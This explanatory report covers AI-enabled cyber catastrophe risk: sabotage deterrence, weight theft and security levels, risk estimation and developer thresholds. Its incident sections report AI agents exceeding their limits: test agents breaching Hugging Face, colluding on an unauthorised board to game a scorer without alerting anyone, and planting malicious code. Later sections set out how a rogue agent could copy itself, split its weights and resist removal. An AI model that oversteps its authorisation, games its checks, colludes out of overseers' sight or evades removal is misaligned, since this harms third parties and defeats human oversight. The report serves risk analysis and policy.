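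One proposal would use cyberattacks to prevent a dangerous race to build AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival build an AI system strong enough to dominate it. The threatened state would sabotage the project first, perhaps by secretly corrupting the system's training, hacking a data centre's power supply or cooling, or, if that failed, bombing the building. Since each state would expect this, none would race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists.

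Sabotaging a rival's data centre could itself start a war. A state can't reveal a hidden flaw in the data centre without giving the rival a chance to fix it, so a cyber threat alone may not deter anyone. Missiles, which everyone can see, make the threat more believable, but they also make it more dangerous because firing them at a nuclear power's territory could escalate the conflict.

It is also unclear when a state would act. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, but they can't easily tell how close a training run is to producing a system that could dominate them. A nervous government might attack too early, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for domination. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states agree in advance on which steps would follow which provocations, and build data centres far from cities. Remote sites would reduce deaths from a strike, but they wouldn't show either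 side whether the other intended to stop after that strike.

### What restraint has and hasn't shown

No publicly known cyberattack has led to the use of a nuclear weapon. Gartzke and Lindsay see notable restraint even in Stuxnet and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity companies, in which stronger states spent years cautiously probing weaker ones. Volt Typhoon's unused access to American infrastructure also suggests restraint. States seem to accept much spying without treating it as an act of war.

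But neither Iran nor Ukraine had nuclear weapons, and no two nuclear powers have fought a long conventional war since hacking became a normal military tool. The record is good evidence that hacking between nuclear powers can stay contained in peacetime, but it provides little evidence about what would happen in a major war in which each side attacked the other's satellites. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that attacks on nuclear command raise "a still miniscule risk slightly more", but they take the increase seriously because a nuclear war would be so destructive.

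### Human control and a hotline

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026), the American, Chinese and Russian presidents declared on 19 November that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but they set no date for talks on reducing nuclear risks. Xi Jinping also proposed a way for the three countries to communicate in a crisis.

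The United States and China have gone further on human control. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how it would monitor the other's compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

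Human control would stop a faulty program from launching missiles by itself, but it offers much less protection against false data, because the person in charge would see the same false warning as the program.

In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. Bessent had proposed an alert system days before the presidents met in Washington, and *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept export controls on chips out of the proposal. The two governments described the channel in nearly identical terms, except that the White House wrote "SI incidents", from Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). At the time, neither had defined an incident or named the agency that would use the channel, according to VietNamNet's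 *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. On 10 November Bessent still said only that the two sides had agreed to establish it.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo expects the channel to be used when, for example, an AI agent gets into the other country's computers without permission. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

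A call through this channel could help most when an agent had acted without orders. But a government that had ordered the attack would also deny it, so the caller might have to share records of what the agent did and how it got in to be believed. Those records could expose the caller's own secrets.

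## How could stolen or uncontrolled AI systems turn a breach into a catastrophe?

A thief who breaks into an AI company and copies the weights of a powerful model can use the model to plan attacks on a power grid or to help design a biological weapon. In 2026, AI systems also broke into companies without anyone telling them to. Either kind of breach could increase existential risk, but how much depends on what happens next, and there is very little evidence about that.

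### Why nobody can recall a stolen model

Stealing a model means copying its weights, so the developer still has the model and may not notice the theft. The developer can't delete the thief's copy, and if the thief publishes it, anyone can download it and pass it on. By 2024 RAND knew of one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak led to a known disaster, but both models were far weaker than those of 2026.

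Someone who steals a model's weights avoids most of the developer's safeguards, because the developer's filters and records of customers' requests are on its own computers. The stolen model will still tend to refuse harmful requests, as it learned to do in training, but the thief can train it further until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing power than building a new model.

Stealing a model also saves the thief the cost of training it, which is most of the expense. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attempt on its simulated company network would cost at most $500. The newest models may cost more to run, but still far less than they cost to train.

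How much a thief gains from stealing a model depends on what anyone can download. If open-weight models trail the best public ones by about five months, stealing one of those public models puts a criminal group roughly five months ahead of what it could download. Developers also have models they haven't released, and stealing one of those could give a longer lead.

A developer's research insights are worth stealing as well as its model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer can't isolate these insights the way it can isolate weights, because they exist in code, documents and people's memories, and a brief conversation can reveal some of them. A rival with plenty of chips might gain more from knowing how to train the next model than from a copy of the current one.

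### Security levels for weights

RAND defined five security levels for AI developers, SL1 to SL5. Each is meant to stop attackers at the matching operational capacity (OC) level, so SL3 should stop OC3 attackers.

| Level | Attacks it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Reputable cloud services, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort (OC2) | Weights kept on servers only, outside security reviews |
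| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Tightly restricted access, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights cut off from outside networks except when serving users, eight layers |

The hardware limit at SL4 relies on the size of the weights, which can run to terabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, a terabyte can be copied out in under three hours. At one megabyte a second it takes more than 11 days, which gives defenders time to notice. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits would do a lot of good with little downside, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

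They disagreed even more about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. It also listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery and extortion, and warned that a strong defence against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a weak defence against another.

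### What outsiders know about developers' security

Developers generally don't publish which security level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker could only estimate it. An essay for the American think tank IFP, written before 2026, argued that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a determined attack by the most capable states.

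The essay also criticised the developers' plans. Google DeepMind intended to use only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made chemical or biological terrorism significantly more likely. Those plans may have changed. The field is still working out what the highest level requires, and the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026.

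Outsiders can learn a little more from reported breaches. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day the company launched Project Glasswing. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned about its technology. Neither account describes a theft of weights, but an intruder who wanted them could also start with a contractor's account or a company's internal messages.

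Competition discourages companies from spending more on security. The IFP essay notes that a developer would suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and may fall behind its rivals if it alone invests heavily in security. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recommends SL3 for the models available when it was published, because criminals might steal and publish them. Its author believes that only SL5 would provide assurance of safety, but that even a safety-focused company shouldn't adopt it alone while less careful companies rush ahead. That may be sensible advice for one company, but if every developer follows it, none will reach SL5.

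### Theft and the race to build AI

Theft could also raise the risk without anyone misusing the stolen model. Ladish and Heim (2022), in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) one of the technologies most likely to cause human extinction and think its developers need to be extremely cautious. A developer with a secure lead can delay a release for more safety tests, but one that expects rivals to steal its work has less time. Theft also gives the technology to people who may skip the tests. A 2023 research agenda likewise gave priority to preventing theft.

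The argument depends on states wanting the technology enough to steal it. Ladish and Heim note that governments need only believe AI is strategically important, even if they are mistaken. They cite as a precedent the Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013. They also expect attacks on chip makers and other suppliers. Hackers who may have been teenagers had recently broken into the chip maker NVIDIA, so breaching some valuable targets did not require a state's resources.

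These examples are good evidence that people steal valuable technology, but they don't show that theft makes the victims less careful. Theft might even weaken the incentive to race, because a company gains less from an expensive lead if others can copy it. Ladish and Heim's conclusion still seems more likely, since companies and governments that fear losing a lead usually try to extend it. In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said that companies were still not secure enough but that he thought the problem was solvable.

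### AI systems that attacked without orders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models reached the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not released the main model involved.

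*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, cooperated through an unauthorised message board. They were trying to make an automatic scorer accept cheating in a hacking test, and their messages show that they expected Hugging Face to hold useful information. About 700 took part in the attack, according to the Center for AI Safety. Some agents recognised that the people running the test had not intended this, and some of those declined to join, but none alerted a human.

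The breach caused no known injuries or physical damage, but Hugging Face had to investigate thousands of actions on its systems. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's account of the breach, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". According to OpenAI's updates, cited in Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents also made limited use of four accounts on other services.

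The limited harm is only partly reassuring, because hundreds of agents attacked another company without anyone giving them a destructive goal. METR has argued that investigations of such incidents should examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Greenblatt and two METR researchers had little time to find this out in the July investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

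According to the contents list of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, a customer's agent would have been less likely to get this far. But someone who stole the same model's weights could run it without those safeguards.

Anthropic then found similar incidents of its own. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In one case, malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Anthropic regards the incidents as failures of both security and alignment, meaning that the models also behaved in ways the company did not want.

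An agent that AISI was testing on the live internet tried to add malicious code to a project on the software-sharing site GitHub. A student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who thought the agent was a person, caught the attempt, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Center for AI Safety. The attempt caused no known damage, but the testers can't count on an alert outsider to prevent harm next time.

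AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web reported in September that the model completed a supply-chain attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other organisations will install. The test was a simulation with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests turned off, so the percentages don't measure how often the public version would behave this way. The results suggest that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at staying within its instructions.

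All these incidents seem to be what *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) calls deviations, events that cause some harm but are relatively easy to contain. The other end of its scale is strict loss of control, which means an outcome as severe and permanent as human extinction.

### Military agents that copy themselves

A state might deliberately build an AI system that attacks on its own and then lose control of it. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that this could happen well before anyone builds a superintelligence. They found AI tools that could already handle each stage of an attack except the last, in which the attacker decides how and when to do the damage. The main remaining task was to combine the tools into one reliable system. By May 2026, a single model could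 sometimes complete AISI's simulated industrial attack, which supports this part of their argument.

Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening civilians gives a state leverage over its enemies. A weaker state might also want a "cyber dead hand" that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. Dubber and Lazar fear that competition would push states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

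An AI agent that escaped control would not run out of fuel and ammunition as a military drone eventually does, and it could copy itself to computers in many countries. It could also divide its weights among several machines and keep spare copies of each part to replace any that defenders removed. Defenders might never be sure that they had found every copy.

Even if all this happened, it might not be an existential catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar use a definition of catastrophic risk whose lower end includes the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and they don't claim that a rogue agent would destroy humanity's prospects.

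One of the three remedies Dubber and Lazar propose is counter-proliferation, in which states keep these agents away from criminals and proxy groups, and researchers consider the risks before publishing dangerous models or code. As a warning, they cite the Shadow Brokers, a group that released hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency. Dubber and Lazar reject a treaty ban as a solution because inspectors couldn't easily check whether states were complying. But counter-proliferation also depends on restraint by the states that most want the weapons.

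Dubber and Lazar also recommend defensive AI that spots unusual activity in infrastructure networks, lures rogue agents into decoy systems and disrupts them with corrupted data. Nobody has tested this against an agent like the ones they describe, and the agent might learn to recognise decoys. Their remaining proposal is analogue resilience, which means separating networks and keeping manual controls and paper records. This would help against human hackers too, so it is worth doing even if they are wrong about military agents.

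### Could defenders remove a rogue agent?

Some evidence suggests that models can copy themselves under easy conditions. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues told two freely available models to make a working copy of themselves. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. The models already had access to their own weights, and nobody was trying to stop them. In *RepliBench* (2025), AISI tested the separate skills a model would need to spread over the internet. The best models could rent computers from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. Both studies are old for this field, and newer models would probably do better.

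An agent running on a closed model usually can't copy itself so easily, because it sends and receives text but has no direct access to the weights. It would first have to steal them from the model's developer, so RAND's measures against human thieves would also make it harder for an AI system to escape.

Computing power is a more serious obstacle. Dubber and Lazar point out that WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world with only a few hundred kilobytes of code each, but a one-terabyte model is millions of times larger. At 100 gigabytes per chip, the model needs ten chips just to load. An agent could leave small pieces of code on thousands of office computers, but the full model could run only where there were enough suitable chips.

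Dubber and Lazar concede that splitting a model across distant machines would slow it down and could make it easier to detect. If 20 machines shared the work and each step between them took a twentieth of a second, the model would produce about one token a second. At that speed, the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for one attack would take more than three years. Much of that total is text the model reads, which it can process faster, but writing even a tenth of it would take almost four months. The agent could do some of the work in parallel, but it would still react slowly to engineers working against it. Dubber and Lazar expect better engineering to reduce these problems within a few years.

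Defenders can look for a stolen or uncontrolled model in places that have the chips to run it. The US government agency NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to rely on commercial data centres, which makes legal orders to take the models down more effective. A data centre's owner may also notice that someone is using expensive chips without paying. These protections would be much weaker if a hostile state ran the model in its own data centres, or if developers learned to fit the same abilities into a much smaller model.

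Copying so much data might also attract attention. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies without anyone noticing in time. Those thefts show that monitoring can be weak, but a large model may be several times that size, and the agent would have to go unnoticed each time it transferred a full copy.

The Hugging Face breach suggests that defenders can act quickly once they detect an intruder. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials involved when OpenAI asked it to. OpenAI was much slower to recognise the danger. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the breach had appeared in OpenAI's research systems in May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several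 warnings. There is no public sign that the agents took their weights elsewhere, but if they had done so before anyone understood what was happening, turning off OpenAI's computers would no longer have stopped them.

Defenders can restore essential services without finding every copy of the AI system, because many utilities can disconnect their equipment and run it by hand. But copies left on servers abroad could attack again, so a utility might have to stay disconnected for a long time.

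### The steps nobody has shown

Several more things would have to go wrong before an incident like the one at Hugging Face became an existential catastrophe.

| Step | Public evidence by late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| AI agents attack real organisations without orders | Shown in tests at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Many agents cooperate for days without alerting anyone | Shown at OpenAI |
| A leading model's weights leave the developer permanently | Shown for older models that people leaked, but not for an escaping agent |
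| A model copies itself and keeps running on computers it has taken over | Parts of this shown in controlled tests |
| The copies survive a determined effort to remove them | Not shown |
| They cause mass deaths in many countries | Not shown |
| Humanity never recovers | Not shown |

A human thief can skip some of these steps. For example, a state could run a stolen model in its own data centres, so the model wouldn't need to copy itself or hide. But to cause a catastrophe, the thief would still have to use it for something far worse than any past cyberattack. A long blackout would probably not be enough, so the harm would more likely come from a biological weapon, a nuclear war, or the thief's own attempt to build a much more powerful AI system.

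An uncontrolled agent would also need a reason to keep going. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were trying to beat a scoring system, which gave them no obvious reason to attack a power grid or to survive after the test. An agent that a military had trained to retaliate would be more dangerous, because its makers would have built it to cause damage and might have designed it to resist removal. No public evidence shows that any state has deployed such an agent.

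These gaps are less reassuring to anyone who expects developers to build AI far more capable than people. Such a system might find a way to run on fewer chips, or persuade people to give it more. The failures of earlier models would then be a poor guide to what it could do, and the first clear evidence that an agent could survive attempts to remove it might come from one that had already escaped.

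## How can the risk be estimated, and when should safeguards begin?

Knowing that an attack is possible doesn't tell anyone how much to spend on preventing it. For that, analysts estimate how often the attack would happen and what it would cost. The basic calculation multiplies four numbers:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts by each per year × chance of success × damage per success

Estimating risk works tolerably well for common crimes such as ransomware, which leave plenty of records, but badly for the rare attacks that could cause a catastrophe. AI developers mostly avoid such estimates and decide when to add safeguards by testing what a model can do.

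### A small example

Suppose ten groups want to sabotage water utilities. All the figures here are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | What AI might change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 10 groups | 15 groups | People without industrial skills can take part |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 | Each attack takes less preparation |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | Attackers recover from more of their mistakes |
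| Damage per success | $20 million | $25 million | Attackers choose more important equipment |
| Expected yearly loss | $20 million | $112.5 million | |

The loss grows more than fivefold even though no factor more than doubles. Defenders can halve the loss by halving any one factor.

Very different risks can have the same expected loss, because it is an average. An expected loss of $20 million a year could mean one successful attack of that size in a typical year, or a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of a $100 billion blackout. Utilities could budget for the attacks, but the blackout would overwhelm them.

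### Nine kinds of attack

The most detailed attempt to fill in the formula is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 study led by the non-profit SaferAI. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, then favoured combinations that had been common in the past. They dropped those that seemed unrealistic, closely resembled another, or left little room for AI to help. This left nine scenarios: six mainly criminal, such as phishing and ransomware, two of infrastructure sabotage and one of espionage.

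They assumed that OC1 amateurs generally can't attack critical infrastructure. That is reasonable for a power grid but doubtful for a small water utility, given how easily hackers made the tank at Muleshoe overflow. Crude attacks on many small utilities probably deserved a scenario of their own.

The researchers divided each attack into steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue in which the American non-profit MITRE sorts attackers' actions under 14 objectives. An attack succeeds only if every included step does, so they multiplied the steps' probabilities, estimating each on the assumption that the previous step had worked. This keeps the model manageable but leaves out alternative routes and partial success. For example, an intruder who gets in but leaves obvious traces counts the same as one who gets in unnoticed.

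For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the risk without useful AI, from incident reports, police data and security companies' figures. They then translated AI test scores into changes in the four factors, which is the weakest part of the method. The tests came from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles ranked by how long the fastest human team took, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For each factor, experts estimated what its value would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task.

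The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within those limits. They then discussed and revised their answers. A single scenario required 50 estimates from each expert per round, so the human experts covered only ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented experts, and one real expert checked the figures for implausible values.

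### Can a model stand in for experts?

In the ransomware scenario, Claude's estimates could be compared directly with those of human experts. Its estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences grew when multiplied together, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's. Claude also sometimes made the illogical estimate that an AI system able to solve a harder task would provide less uplift than one able to solve only easier tasks.

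The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they had overlooked the starting value.

The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a possible value for each factor and multiplies the values together. Each draw took all its values from one expert, so the result reflects the fact that people who are pessimistic about one factor are often pessimistic about the others. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers with a 5% chance of success, another expects 20 with a 15% chance, and each attacker tries once. Averaging each factor across the experts first gives 15 attackers at 10%, or 1.5 expected successes. Multiplying each expert's own values first gives 0.5 and 3, which average 1.75.

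The researchers considered two levels of AI capability. The lower was the best performance they knew of in October 2025, about 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The higher was a hypothetical system that could solve nearly every task in both benchmarks. The lower level raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and the higher level raised it much further.

The risk fell at the lower level for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude attributed this to unreliable AI tools, which would get in skilled attackers' way. But part of the fall came from the method, because Claude gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which cut off the high values that had raised the average.

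AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones. This casts only slight doubt on the common view that amateurs gain most, because human experts estimated the uplift in just one scenario.

### The two sabotage scenarios

In both infrastructure scenarios, an OC4 state team attacks an electricity company. In the smaller one, tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days. In the larger one, the attackers disrupt about 30 substations at once and cut power to about a million of the company's 7 to 9 million customers.

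Neither attack is close to a national catastrophe. If each of the million customers is a household of three, the loss would be roughly $430 million a day at GovAI's figure of about $143 per person-day. To cause even $2 billion in losses, 2% of the loss in GovAI's $100 billion blackout, the attackers would need to keep the power off for almost five days, or about 14 million person-days.

For the larger utility, Claude's simulated experts judged that the best AI of 2025 could not yet meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve the hardest test tasks probably could. At that higher level, the estimated number of groups attacking large utilities grew relative to the number attacking small ones, but the estimated number of successful attacks grew less for large utilities than for small ones. Both results could be right, because AI might lead more groups to try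 a well-defended target without making most of them skilled enough to succeed.

These estimates are very uncertain. Across the nine scenarios, the range of plausible losses almost always widened as AI improved, and all four factors contributed to the uncertainty. The researchers assumed that attackers could use AI without restrictions and that defenders didn't improve, which probably makes the risk look too high. Claude's low estimates of quantities have the opposite effect. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

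The study has also become outdated quickly. Its higher level of AI probably now describes the leading models better than its lower one, but the human experts were least certain about the higher level.

### Why past losses mislead

No recorded cyberattack has credibly caused $100 billion in damage, but we can infer surprisingly little from that about the chance of one. Suppose the chance is the same every year and 25 years have passed without such an attack. Even if the chance were 11% a year, there would be a 5% probability of seeing no such attack in that time. The record is therefore evidence against an annual chance much above 11%, but we can't use it to tell 2% from 0.002%.

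The chance of an attack also changes over time. Unlike a hurricane, an attacker chooses the weakest utility, changes methods when defenders improve, and may hold back for years until a war begins.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn against what Nassim Taleb called the Lucretius problem, the assumption that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened. They divide catastrophes into ones that people have observed, ones they have only imagined, and ones nobody has thought of. Past losses cover only the first group. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) add that AI systems change too quickly for past incidents to be a sufficient guide to future harm.

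Insurers face a similar problem with every rare disaster. In the simplest catastrophe model that Carpenter and colleagues describe, disasters occur at random at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. If disasters occur once every 50 years and cost $10 billion each, on average, the expected loss is $200 million a year. For floods or earthquakes, physical science helps estimate both the rate and the loss. For a deliberate attack on a power grid, the loss is easier to estimate than the rate, because the rate depends on what a few people decide to do.

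American terrorism insurance shows how insurers can estimate losses from an event without precedent. In 2024 the government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program instructed insurers to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive material through part of Atlanta. Nothing like this had happened in any city. The program specified the street corner, the time and the wind so that every insurer would estimate losses from the same event, and it did not ask how likely the attack was.

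Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI catastrophes and add likelihoods. One team would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, would estimate each scenario's probability and cost. The groups should be separate because people who have invented a disaster may find it too convincing. An agency would combine these estimates with evidence from real events, publish the result and start again with a new scenario. Besides helping to price the risk, the best scenarios would identify decisions that would have prevented the catastrophe.

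They support the procedure with a mathematical model, but several difficulties would remain in practice. Underwriters have no special knowledge of a foreign government's intentions. Each detail added to a scenario makes the scenario less likely, though it may seem more believable. Analysts can add up the probabilities of different scenarios only if the scenarios don't overlap, and an attack on the grid could easily appear in several. Unlike hurricane models, published attack scenarios could also give attackers ideas. The loss estimates would probably be useful well before anyone could trust the probabilities.

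Some analysts describe the risk without numbers. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces how a dangerous ability could lead to an event and then to harm. This kind of analysis can show where to intervene, but not which of two dangers to spend money on first.

### What 272 experts estimated

Another way to estimate the probability is to ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts from 37 countries answered in three rounds between September and November 2025, and between rounds they saw other participants' anonymous answers and reasons. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely they thought each was over the next five years.

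For "weapons and cyberattacks", they estimated an average 21% probability of catastrophic harm, with a 95% interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. Their average estimate was 12% if organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. When the whole panel chose their three greatest concerns from 24 risks, 26.8% of participants selected this one, more than any other.

The 21% covers biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as cyberattacks, and the survey didn't separate them, so it can't be read as the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (an average of $20 billion a year), or damage to something like democracy on the scale of a civilisation, none of which is close to human extinction. Two experts who gave the same number could therefore have had different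 disasters in mind.

The 95% interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average opinion, so the true risk could easily lie outside it. Many participants study AI risks professionally, and some volunteered for the survey, so the panel may be more worried than experts in general. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They cite forecasting tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but at least one tournament used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million, which explains some of the gap.

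The fall from 21% to 12% is also hard to interpret because the survey didn't specify the protective measures, so each expert could imagine a different set. The researchers note that even a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. By that standard governments should already be acting, but developers can't use an average for such a broad category to decide which model needs which safeguard.

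### Thresholds based on ability

In principle, one could use the risk formula to decide when safeguards are worth their cost. In the invented example, AI adds $92.5 million to the expected yearly loss. Safeguards that prevented four-fifths of that increase would save $74 million a year, so they would be worthwhile if they cost less than that. The SaferAI researchers suggest adding a factor to the formula for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI.

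Developers usually rely on capability thresholds instead. Their great advantage is that a company can test a model before release without guessing how many people might misuse it. But a model's ability is what Chin calls a hazard, a possible source of harm that can also be used for good. The SaferAI researchers object that a company can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk if it never estimates that risk.

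The main documents are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. The table paraphrases their 2025 versions. Companies revise these rules often. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its rules after the Hugging Face breach.

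| Developer | Cyber ability that triggers action | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, "High" | Removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Strong safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
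| Google DeepMind | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | A reasoned case, before general release, that the risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic | No formal cyber threshold | Decisions case by case |
| Microsoft | Gives significant help to someone seeking to carry out a highly disruptive attack, including on infrastructure | Measures to lower the risk before release, or a pause if none is adequate |

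Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's thresholds concern uplift, so applying them properly requires comparing attackers who have the model with attackers who don't. OpenAI's thresholds mostly describe what the model can do, which is easier to test. Even so, completing one of AISI's undefended ranges doesn't prove that a model can defeat a well-defended target.

Developers can act cautiously without a formal threshold, as Anthropic did when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Adopting a threshold also doesn't guarantee that development will halt. According to Semafor, Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy dropped the promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

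OpenAI's thresholds focus on well-defended targets, but many small utilities are not well defended. A model well below OpenAI's "High" threshold could help someone find hundreds of controllers with factory passwords. OpenAI also designed its framework to prevent severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. GovAI's suggested $10 billion threshold would trigger safeguards much earlier.

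### What the "Critical" label changed for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cyber ability in February 2026, as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was "Critical". Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as "Critical", a first for any of its models, and began releasing it two days later.

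OpenAI released Astra despite the label, but the label did affect who could use the model's hacking abilities. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full abilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI planned to offer less restricted access to more organisations through a programme called Daybreak. In the risk formula, these limits mainly reduce the number of attackers who can use the model's full abilities, but they would do little if someone stole the weights.

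The label's effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a delay to the company's largest planned training run, which didn't go ahead until 28 August. OpenAI might have taken some of these steps because of the breach, even without any threshold.

OpenAI was right to begin safeguards before it was sure they were needed. Its first "Critical" model came only seven months after its first "High" one, so waiting for a confirmed result would have left little time to design new safeguards. A false alarm might delay a product by a few weeks, which is less harmful than the theft of a model that nobody can recall.

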